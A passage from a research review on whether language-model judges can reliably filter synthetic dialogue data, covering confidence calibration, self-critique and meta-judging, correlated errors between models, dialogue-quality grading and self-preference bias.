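On JudgeBench, a hard benchmark, the probes reduced expected calibration error from 14.5 points to 7.7 for the Llama 70B judge and from 10.7 to 5.9 for Qwen 32B. On RewardBench, they were less well calibrated than stated confidence for all six main judges, because they assigned too little confidence to verdicts that were usually right.

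The probes barely changed discrimination. On JudgeBench, AUROC across seven judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence and from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probes. For Llama 70B, the probe raised it from 0.580 to 0.581. A probe may therefore make it easier to choose a threshold in advance, but it won't help a filter much to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

Radharapu and colleagues find that verdicts with high probe confidence are more accurate than those with high stated confidence, though there are fewer of them. A probe would therefore suit a filter meant to discard only the surest cases. CLCA can't use one, because OpenAI doesn't give users access to GPT-4's activations. A probe also needs labelled verdicts, and a developer who has those can recalibrate the stated confidence directly.

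### Newer judges and softer questions

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can find factual and logical errors, which is very different from judging the quality of a conversation. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) used GPT-5 for a task closer to that. GPT-5 read a reference story and two others, decided which of the two had the more similar narrative, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Annotators in India and Nigeria independently judged 100 of these sets, and the two groups agreed with each other 86% of the time.

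GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 81% of the time. It gave 69 of the 100 sets a confidence of 5, and agreement on those was 92.8%. Together, these figures imply about 55% agreement on the other 31. At confidence 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance, so a filter would lose little by ignoring those verdicts.

The table compares confident verdicts with the rest in this study and the two earlier ones, using each study's own threshold for high confidence. In the JudgeBench and story rows, the last column is calculated from the overall accuracy.

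| Judge | Task | Share of verdicts that were confident | Confident verdicts correct | Other verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Survey answers (Dong and colleagues) | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Survey answers (Dong and colleagues) | 97% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | JudgeBench (Tian and colleagues) | 38% | 83% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | JudgeBench (Tian and colleagues) | 43% | 54% | 33% |
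| Mistral-Nemo | JudgeBench (Tian and colleagues) | 89% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | Similar stories (Thennal D K and Hatzel) | 69% | 93% | 55% |

Accuracy levels aren't comparable across tasks, so the useful comparison is within each row. Four of the six judges were at least 20 percentage points more accurate when confident. The other two, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Nemo, were confident about nearly everything and were no more accurate when confident.

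Thennal D K and Hatzel warn that keeping only the most confident verdicts probably favours easy cases. GPT-5's confidence-5 verdicts matched the annotators' 97% of the time when the annotators were also highly confident, but only about two-thirds of the time when the annotators were doubtful. A dialogue filter that removed only the conversations its judge confidently labelled bad would likewise tend to catch blatant faults, such as repetition, and leave subtler ones in the data.

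The best current models are also much better calibrated than those in the older studies. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models to label texts and conversations for qualities such as politeness, persuasion and empathy, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The best model's median expected calibration error (ECE) across the tasks was 6.6 points, but 16 of the 19 models were above 15.7 points.

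That 15.7 was the score of Jev, a commercial model built to choose among fixed labels and return a probability for each. Jev's average results hide a large difference between tasks. On the typical task, it was right on about 82% of the items to which it gave at least 90% confidence. On empathy in peer-support conversations, it was right on only 38% of such items, when it would have been right on about 37% with no useful information. A developer could not have detected this problem by checking Jev's confidence on other qualities. The 19 language models also did poorly on the empathy task, scoring below random guessing on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels.

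### Where the overconfidence comes from

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models, which have had only their initial training, as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They point to evidence that instruction tuning and training on human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks may add to this by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it, and a judge that writes its verdict and then rates its confidence is rating its own answer.

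A small model's internal activations can predict its errors better than its stated confidence does. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers but got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe of its internal activations reached 0.81 on the same questions.

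Cacioli then tried to train the model to state its confidence better. The target confidence for each question was the model's share of correct answers in ten attempts. The first try failed because Cacioli had kept only the questions that the model usually got right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This left almost no examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.51.

With all the questions included, it rose to 0.77. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%. Its overall accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli added this second experiment after seeing the first one fail, so it needs repeating.

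Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings, using two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left everything else unchanged, and traced which internal components altered the rating.

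In both models, a small group of components in the middle and later layers had most of the effect on stated confidence, and the group was largely the same across different sets of questions. These components responded to the model having given an answer, mostly regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues infer that they give the model a default tendency towards high confidence, separate from the parts that retrieve facts.

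Weakening the components' effect reduced one model's ECE on a set of obscure factual questions from 49 points to 11. This is good evidence that the components cause the high confidence ratings, but weaker evidence that the remaining confidence is useful, because lowering every rating by a similar amount would also reduce the ECE on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

It's unclear how much of this applies to GPT-4, a much larger model, when it judges a conversation rather than a fact. But GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Nemo also showed nearly constant high confidence when they acted as judges. The first thing to check in any confidence-based filter is therefore how often the judge expresses doubt.

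### Three words and a disputed answer

Calculating the expected calibration error for CLCA's labels "very confident", "confident" and "not sure" requires deciding what percentage each label stands for. Discrimination is easier to measure because it requires only the share of correct verdicts at each level.

With so few confidence levels, the judge's stated confidence isn't much help unless it uses all of them. For example, a judge might be wrong 30% of the time, answer "not sure" for 5% of its verdicts, and give all the others the same higher confidence. Even if every "not sure" verdict were wrong, its AUROC would be only 0.58, because most of its errors would have the same confidence as its correct verdicts.

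CLCA's prompts probably also make the judge's stated confidence less reliable than it could be. They don't define the words the judge uses to state its confidence, and they tell it not to explain its answer. GPT-5, by contrast, wrote an analysis of the stories before rating its confidence, and its instructions explained what the lowest and highest ratings meant. Radharapu and colleagues found that confidence was better calibrated when the prompt encouraged the judge to reason through its doubts.

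The most relevant evidence for CLCA is still Dong and colleagues' result for GPT-4, because they tested the same family of judge on a subjective question. Given that result, it is reasonable to expect GPT-4's confident verdicts to be right more often than its doubtful ones. But their question had a definite answer, because the person in each description had already stated a preference. There is no definite answer to whether a conversation fits Mexican culture, and Mexican readers may disagree about it.

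Calibration is hard to define when readers disagree. Suppose that, for each of 100 dialogues, 60% of readers from the culture think it fits and 40% think it doesn't. A judge labels every dialogue "aligned" with 95% confidence. If the majority view counts as correct, the judge is always right and slightly underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5 points. If the view of one randomly chosen reader per dialogue counts as correct, the judge is right about 60% of the time and severely overconfident, with an ECE of about 35 points.

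Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 against measuring calibration in the usual way when people disagree on the answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites this as a reason to compare a model's uncertainty with the whole spread of human answers. On that view, the ideal judge in the example would report 60% confidence.

There is little evidence so far that judges' confidence reflects human disagreement. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, on politeness, included each annotator's score. Every model's confidence correlated very weakly at best with how much the annotators disagreed (at most 0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is discouraging because politeness is a large part of what a cultural judge assesses.

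The judge's verdicts on quality may be more reliable than its verdicts on culture. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five language-model judges, including GPT-4, and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On how well the answers did the task, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% as strong as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as strong. These figures are about the judges' ratings, not their confidence, but they are a reason to test CLCA's confidence words separately for quality and culture.

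Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty caused by missing knowledge and uncertainty in the question itself, and "not sure" can mean either. If GPT-4 were unsure about the Puebla argument over a repair bill, it might not know how Mexican customers usually talk to mechanics, or it might know that Mexicans differ. A Mexican reader could supply the missing knowledge but couldn't resolve a real difference of opinion. CLCA's filter treats the two cases alike, even though a dialogue that divides Mexican readers may well deserve a place in the training data, while one that GPT-4 doesn't understand needs a better-informed judge.

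## Does a critique of the first verdicts catch their errors?

A second pass catches some of a judge's errors, but the gain is usually small when the same model reviews its own verdicts with no new information, as in CLCA's critique.

### Reasons for and against a second look

Having a model evaluate a judge's verdicts is called meta-judging. An early example is Meta-Rewarding Language Models, by Wu and colleagues (2024). According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), one model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgements, and the results are used to train it as a judge. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, object that such work measured meta-judging only by how well the judge performed afterwards, which doesn't show how many wrong verdicts the meta-judging caught.

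Reviewing may be easier than judging because the task is narrower. A reviewer needs to find only one serious fault to overturn a verdict of "good", and it is instructed to look for one. A judge that missed a repetitive ending the first time might detect it on a second reading. In CLCA, the reviewer also gets the quality and culture verdicts together.

Critiquing the first verdicts helps catch careless mistakes but not errors caused by false assumptions. If GPT-4 judges conversations on the false assumption that German colleagues never joke at work, it will probably reject a joking conversation between them and then confirm the rejection on review.

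Seeing the first verdict may also make the reviewer less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% of the time when they couldn't. A reviewer that rarely changes verdicts can correct few errors, though more changes don't necessarily mean better answers.

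*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models are much more likely to correct an error presented as someone else's than the same kind of error in their own output. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error removed 89% of this gap on average, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't start doing so unprompted. CLCA's prompt calls the earlier verdicts "previous judgements" without saying whose they are, which may make GPT-4 more likely to criticise them.

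### What two matching verdicts are worth

Suppose a judge labels 100 dialogues good or bad and gets 20 wrong. A second judge, or the same judge on a second pass, also gets 20 wrong. How useful their agreement is depends on whether they mislabeled the same dialogues.

The correlation between their errors measures this. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With an error rate *e* and a correlation *r*, the share of dialogues that both get wrong is

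*e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 dialogues.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Verdicts differ | Matching verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

If the two passes make unrelated errors, agreement between them raises the chance that a verdict is right from 80% to 94%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the verdicts match more often, but agreement raises that chance only to 86%. A filter whose two passes nearly always agree can therefore look reliable when the second pass is mostly repeating the first.

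The table also shows how many errors a second pass can catch. Of the 20 dialogues that the first verdict gets wrong, the second gets 16 right if the two verdicts' errors are unrelated, 8 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and none if they are identical. But in each case the second verdict also gets wrong an equal number of dialogues that the first got right, so replacing every first verdict with the second would gain nothing. A second pass helps only if it is more accurate than the first, or if there is some way to tell which verdict to trust when they differ.

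### How often models make the same errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

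effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may reflect sentences that people also dispute. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

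Models from different companies still made correlated errors. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

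Combining judges can help even when they are partly dependent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they still did better than any single judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new model family added more than a new prompt. CLCA's critique uses a new prompt with the same model, which can also see the earlier verdicts, so 0.5 may well be too low an estimate of the correlation.

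### Experiments in which models review verdicts

Li and colleagues tested whether reviewing a judge's verdicts can identify the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini first judged the 350 difficult response pairs in JudgeBench, explaining each decision, and was right on 61.7%. Reviewers then scored each verdict from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues kept those scoring above 4.5.

| Reviewer of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | Kept verdicts that were right |
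|---|---|
| No review | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself, overall score | 68.9% |
| One of four models, only "correct" or "wrong" | 61.6% to 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after discussion | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring separately | 77.3% |

Self-review helped, but adding a different model as a second reviewer helped more. The two reviewers did better when they scored separately than when they saw each other's assessments. Li and colleagues suggest that discussion made the reviewers' opinions converge, which would have reduced the benefit of having two.

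The weak result for a plain "correct" or "wrong" is discouraging for CLCA, whose critique also gives one of two labels. CLCA adds a confidence level, though, which might provide some of the benefit of a finer score. All these percentages cover only the verdicts that the reviewer accepted, so a reviewer could get a high percentage by rejecting nearly everything.

Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, barely improved by reviewing its own verdicts. It was right on 50.3% of the pairs before the review and 51.8% after. When GPT-4o reviewed the verdicts instead, accuracy was 67.8%. GPT-4o also had a more detailed scoring guide, so the stronger model may not account for the whole improvement.

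Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the same advantage for unrelated reviewers in a much larger test. They had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and check solutions from themselves, related models and unrelated models. The gain from checking, measured as the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all the solutions, was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked the work of unrelated models. Stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models.

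One explanation is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, but in 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. CLCA's judge does no written checking before its first verdict, so a second pass should have more errors to find. However, its critique also gives a label before any criticism.

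Research on self-correction in general gives mixed results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and argues that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier with them. Better models may not solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a recent finding by Li, in work separate from the meta-judge study, that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do.

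### When self-review works well

The best evidence for self-review comes from real conversations. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,881 messages from online mathematics tutors. The eleven labels included giving a hint and correcting an error. On a second pass, a model checked each label against written definitions and examples, then kept or revised it with a short justification.

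Average agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when models checked their own labels, but only to 0.44 when they checked one another's. Some pairings made the labels worse. Li et al. and Lu et al. found the reverse.

There is reason to be cautious about the size of the gain, because the first pass may have been unusually poor and left many errors for the second to correct. Ahtisham and colleagues built the reference labels by comparing one researcher's labels with Gemini's and having a second person settle the 501 disagreements. That person sided with Gemini 53% of the time, so Gemini's original labels must match the reference on about 88% of the messages. Yet no model, including Gemini, did well on the first pass of the experiment itself.

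Still, the experiment shows that a definite standard helps a reviewer. CLCA's critique step gives GPT-4 no such standard, so GPT-4 can only repeat its general assessment.

Giving a model outside information can help far more than asking it to reconsider. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, asked seven small models whether people's behaviour in short stories fitted the etiquette of their country. The stories covered 75 countries. Without help, the models were right about 49% of the time on average. Telling them the relevant norm raised this to 67%, and then having them reflect on their answers raised it only to 69%.

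Debate with a different model improved on the answers given with the norm by a relative 7% on average, about twice as much as self-reflection did. But both debaters did better than they had with self-reflection in only 9 of the 21 pairings.

The norms in this test came from the Cultural Atlas, which Liu and colleagues had already used to write some of CLCA's scenarios. For dialogues based on those scenarios, they could have given the critique the relevant entry with little extra work. The test was easier than judging a whole conversation, because each story came with the one relevant norm.

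### Combining several judges' critiques

Tian and colleagues propose LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which a model reads the two responses along with several judges' choices, stated confidence and explanations, and then makes the final decision.

On JudgeBench, a majority vote among the judges was right on 80.0% of the pairs. The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, was right on 86.3%, compared with 77.4% when it judged alone. It overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, a net gain of 22 pairs out of 350.

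The choice of fuser mattered a lot. Only 4 of the 12 fusers Tian and colleagues tested beat the majority vote. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, so it was right on just 49.7% of the pairs, the same as when it judged alone. A developer without labelled examples would have had no safe way to tell which fusers were good.

DeepSeek-R1 alone, without any critiques, did almost as well as the best fuser. It answered each question ten times, and its most common answer was right on 85.4% of the pairs, only three pairs fewer. When it acted as the fuser and read other judges' reasons, it was right on 68.6%. Reading those reasons can therefore help, but it can also mislead a model that would have done better alone.

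### What CLCA's critique lacks

The evidence is strongest for using a different model as the reviewer and for giving it outside information. The evidence for written reasons is weaker because these experiments changed other things at the same time. In CLCA's critique, GPT-4 reviews its own labels, which come without written reasons, and it gets no outside information.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often fail to act on clear and accurate feedback. CLCA avoids this problem because its rule uses the critique's label directly instead of relying on the judge to revise its first verdict. But one confident bad label is enough to discard a dialogue, so the critique can't keep a good dialogue that the quality verdict rejected.

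No published test seems to compare CLCA's filter with and without the critique. Liu and colleagues compared only filtered data with unfiltered data, so the quality verdict alone could explain the whole improvement.

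## How well do judges grade dialogue quality, and do they favour their own text?

If the quality verdict mostly determined which dialogues CLCA's filter kept, the filter's reliability depends mainly on how well GPT-4 can tell a good dialogue from a bad one. Judges recognise sound dialogues about as well as people do, but they miss many of the faults that people notice, especially poor empathy, weak common sense and irrelevant replies. Some judges favour their own text, though about as many grade it more harshly than other models' text.

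### The faults that judges miss

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) compared six judges with human annotators on whole conversations. Two models played human users and talked to eight open chatbots in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Annotators with a background in linguistics marked 100 dialogues per language for eight chatbot faults and scored each dialogue from 1 to 5. The judges received the same guidelines.

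The correlation between the judges' overall scores and the annotators' ranged from 0.27 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.45 for OpenAI's o3. The annotators didn't agree closely with one another either.

The results for individual faults are more informative, and the F1 scores depend heavily on the label. For "no fault", every judge scored above 0.8, about as good as one annotator measured against another. For "fault present", the label that matters for finding bad dialogues, even the best judges scored below 0.4 on empathy, common sense and relevance, where people did much better. On empathy and common sense, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above 0.95 for "no fault" but below 0.20 for "fault present".

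In one English dialogue, a user who is sad about the decline of organised religion asks for recent data on religious trends. The chatbot replies by asking whether the user has seen any numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the conversation 5 out of 5 and praised the chatbot for addressing the user's questions. The human score was 3.5, because the chatbot never answered. Its replies are fluent and on topic, so a reader notices the fault only by comparing them with what the user wanted.

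The annotators often disagreed about repetition, which CLCA's quality prompt names as a fault. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read like Cohen's kappa), was between 0.28 and 0.40 for repetition, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for factual errors. Two readers can both notice that a chatbot has made the same point three times and still differ on whether that is a fault. They would probably agree more easily on blatant repetition, such as five turns of nearly identical thanks.

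These results may overstate how well the judges perform. Mendonça and colleagues chose many of the dialogues because GPT-4.1 had found a fault in them, so the sample overrepresents faults that a language model can detect. The annotators also assessed only the chatbot's side, whereas CLCA trains on both speakers.

### A filter that people disagreed with

*MEDAL* tests judges on a benchmark, while in *CoPrUS*, Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024) tested a judge that was already filtering training data. They wanted booking dialogues to include the misunderstandings of real conversations, so they had Llama 3.1 70B write a confused question from the user and a reply that clears it up. Prometheus 2, an open model built to grade other models' text, scored each new utterance from 1 to 5. The system took the first candidate to score 4 or 5, and if ten candidates failed, it used the best of them.

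Volunteers then rated 100 candidates, of which the judge had accepted half and rejected half. Steindl and colleagues report 18% false acceptances and 33% false rejections, and consider this agreement good enough. The percentages appear to be shares of all 100 candidates, which gives the following table.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 32 | 18 | 50 |
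| Judge rejected | 33 | 17 | 50 |

On this reading, the volunteers accepted 64% of the candidates that the judge had accepted and 66% of those it had rejected. The judge rejected 17 of the 35 bad candidates and 33 of the 65 good ones, which is no better than chance.

The judge was also harsher than the volunteers. Its second most common score was 1, which no volunteer gave. But harshness alone can't explain the result, because a judge that was only strict would still have accepted better candidates than it rejected.

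This was a small test of an older judge on single utterances, so it doesn't show that filters in general are useless. The 18% rate of false acceptances can mislead, though, because its denominator includes candidates that the judge rejected. People would have rejected more than a third of the 50 candidates that the judge accepted.

### Grading in other languages

A judge might grade dialogues accurately in English but poorly in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) tested for this by having six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English from the same set of instructions. GPT-5-mini graded 100 dialogues per model in each language. A consistent judge should rank the six models in roughly the same order in every language.

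The judge's rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across three related languages, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, was at least 0.70 between any two of them. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report values near or below zero whenever Estonian was one of the pair. They conclude that a judge's ability to assess coherence doesn't carry over between languages.

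The average scores in the same paper don't support this. In all three languages, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 score highest for coherence, followed by Llama 3.3 70B, then Mixtral, with Command R and Llama 3.1 8B lowest. Only models with adjacent ranks swap places between languages, which gives a tau above 0.8. The paper also gives two different values for Finnish and Hungarian, −0.17 and 0.28. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reported collapse is weak evidence.

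A simpler problem is that the coherence scores hardly vary. In English, all six models averaged at least 2.90 out of 3, so a filter could use these scores for almost nothing in separating them. Three native speakers read 100 of the Estonian dialogues and found about 84% of them coherent. Their objections included customers whose names changed and a customer who needed to return something that hadn't arrived yet.

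In another of Chung and Freienthal's tests, six judges, including the gpt-oss-120b used in the two Japanese projects, read Finnish dialogues and tried to infer the instructions used to generate them. They could tell whether a dialogue was meant to be an email exchange or a live chat only 55–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified the customer's problem, from a list of 20, in about a fifth of cases. The judges may have missed the clues, or the dialogues may not have contained them. Either way, CLCA's quality judge would face the same problem if it had to infer the setting from the conversation.

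### Judges that pass nearly everything

A judge can also fail by approving almost every dialogue. *MIND* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3 70B to turn web pages about mathematics into conversations, for example between a teacher and a student. The same model then graded 140,000 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on four scales: whether the facts were correct, whether the conversation was faithful to the page, how much of the page it preserved, and whether it added useful explanation. About 96% of the conversations averaged at least 3, the threshold for high quality.

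A filter this lenient can remove only a few bad conversations. If 20 of every 100 conversations were bad and the filter removed only four, it would catch at most 20% of the bad ones, even if every discard was right.

Akter and colleagues also graded 20 conversations by hand. Their correctness scores largely agreed with the model's (rank correlation 0.82), but their overall scores were almost uncorrelated with it (0.03). The human graders cared most about information lost from the page, while the model often missed small losses. The model also gave high marks for new knowledge to conversations that added outside claims that were hard to verify, whereas the human graders looked for extra reasoning.

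Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but Akter and colleagues were discouraged enough to drop the judge. They instead discarded only conversations shorter than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

This counts against letting a generator grade its own dialogues, but it doesn't prove self-preference. No other judge graded the conversations, and Llama might have given equally high grades to dialogues from any source. GPT-4.1 gave similarly high grades to the nearly 36,000 dialogues that Mendonça and colleagues generated with other models. It gave 5 out of 5 to more than 80% of the dialogues in every language except German, where the figure was 70%, and it never gave a 1.

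Requiring top marks, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did, is sensible when a judge is lenient. But with a judge like GPT-4.1 in this test, that rule would still keep most of the data if it relied on the overall score alone. Prometheus 2, by contrast, was stricter than the volunteers, and CLCA kept only about a quarter of its dialogues. A developer therefore has to measure how strict a particular judge is before choosing a cut-off.

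### Length, order and consistency

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists length among the known biases of judges, which tend to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. This could be one reason British dialogues passed CLCA's filter most often, since those that passed were also longer than the Japanese ones. Comparing the lengths of kept and discarded dialogues within each culture would help test this.

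The order in which a judge reads two answers can matter even more. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the answers, and three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, changed their verdicts on more than 45% of the pairs. CLCA avoids this problem by grading one dialogue at a time, but it may have a related one because its judge replies with the number of an option. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges' choices can change when the options swap positions or labels. Rerunning some dialogues with "bad" listed before "good" would be an easy way to test for this.

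Two strong judges can also give the same text different scores. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 responses from 0 to 10. The two scores were within half a point of each other for 72% of the responses and within one point for 91%, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Even half a point can decide whether a text near the cut-off is kept. A lenient judge gives most texts high scores, so a strict cut-off will have many texts near it.

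### How to measure self-preference

A model that prefers its own text may be right. If GPT-5 and a much weaker model answer the same question, GPT-5 ought to choose its own answer most of the time. Chen and colleagues express this by treating a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus a bias. The chance that a judge picks its own answer is then

σ(quality gap + bias)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. For a fair judge, the chance is σ(quality gap). Self-preference is the average difference between the two.

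Chen and colleagues estimated a fair judge's verdicts using a panel of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything slightly underrated its own answers, though the 52.3% figure alone would suggest slight favouritism.

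By this measure, small models are far more biased than large ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues recommend larger judges for this reason.

However, some of the small model's excess probably comes from poor judgement. A tiny model that picked answers at random would choose its own half the time, while the panel would almost never choose them over those of a 70-billion-parameter opponent. The model would show an excess of nearly 50 percentage points without favouring itself.

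Yang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, three experts agreed with these labels 80% of the time. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the model made it with the answers in both orders.

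The baseline is how often the model consistently picked a given answer when both came from other models. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 |
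| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear preference, so the common claim that language models prefer their own text is too simple. Large and capable models appear at both ends of the table, which means that choosing a stronger judge does not rule out self-preference.

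Subtracting the baseline corrects for a judge's inconsistency but, contrary to what Yang and colleagues say, does not seem to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. The baseline counts each pair in both directions, so it is about half the share of pairs on which a judge kept its verdict when the order changed. This share was about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and barely 1% for Llama 3.2 3B. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would therefore still seem to favour itself.

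### Style and familiarity

Much of what looks like self-preference may be a preference for a certain style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same attractive style while keeping the content. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B then chose its own answers 7.2 points more often than the panel did, down from 18.7 before the rewriting. Yang and colleagues report that asking a judge to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking a majority vote, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a large bias.

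Familiarity is one possible cause of self-preference. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from similar-sized models and 7.0 on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt cite earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues that found stronger self-preference where perplexity was lower.

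If familiarity contributes to self-preference, training a model on other people's writing should weaken that preference. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama models on answers to everyday questions, written by people, by a mixture of models, or by Llama alone. Self-preference fell most with the human answers, less with the mixture, and least with Llama's answers. This gives developers who train a judge a reason to prefer human examples, or at least examples from several models.

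Chen and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned two small models from different companies on the same chat data. The models' self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the companies' own chat versions. But the shared training data probably made the two models write more alike, which would reduce self-preference without making either model a more independent judge of the other.

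### From choosing between answers to passing or failing a dialogue

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judges choosing between two answers to a single request. In a filter, the effect of self-preference depends on who wrote the dialogues.

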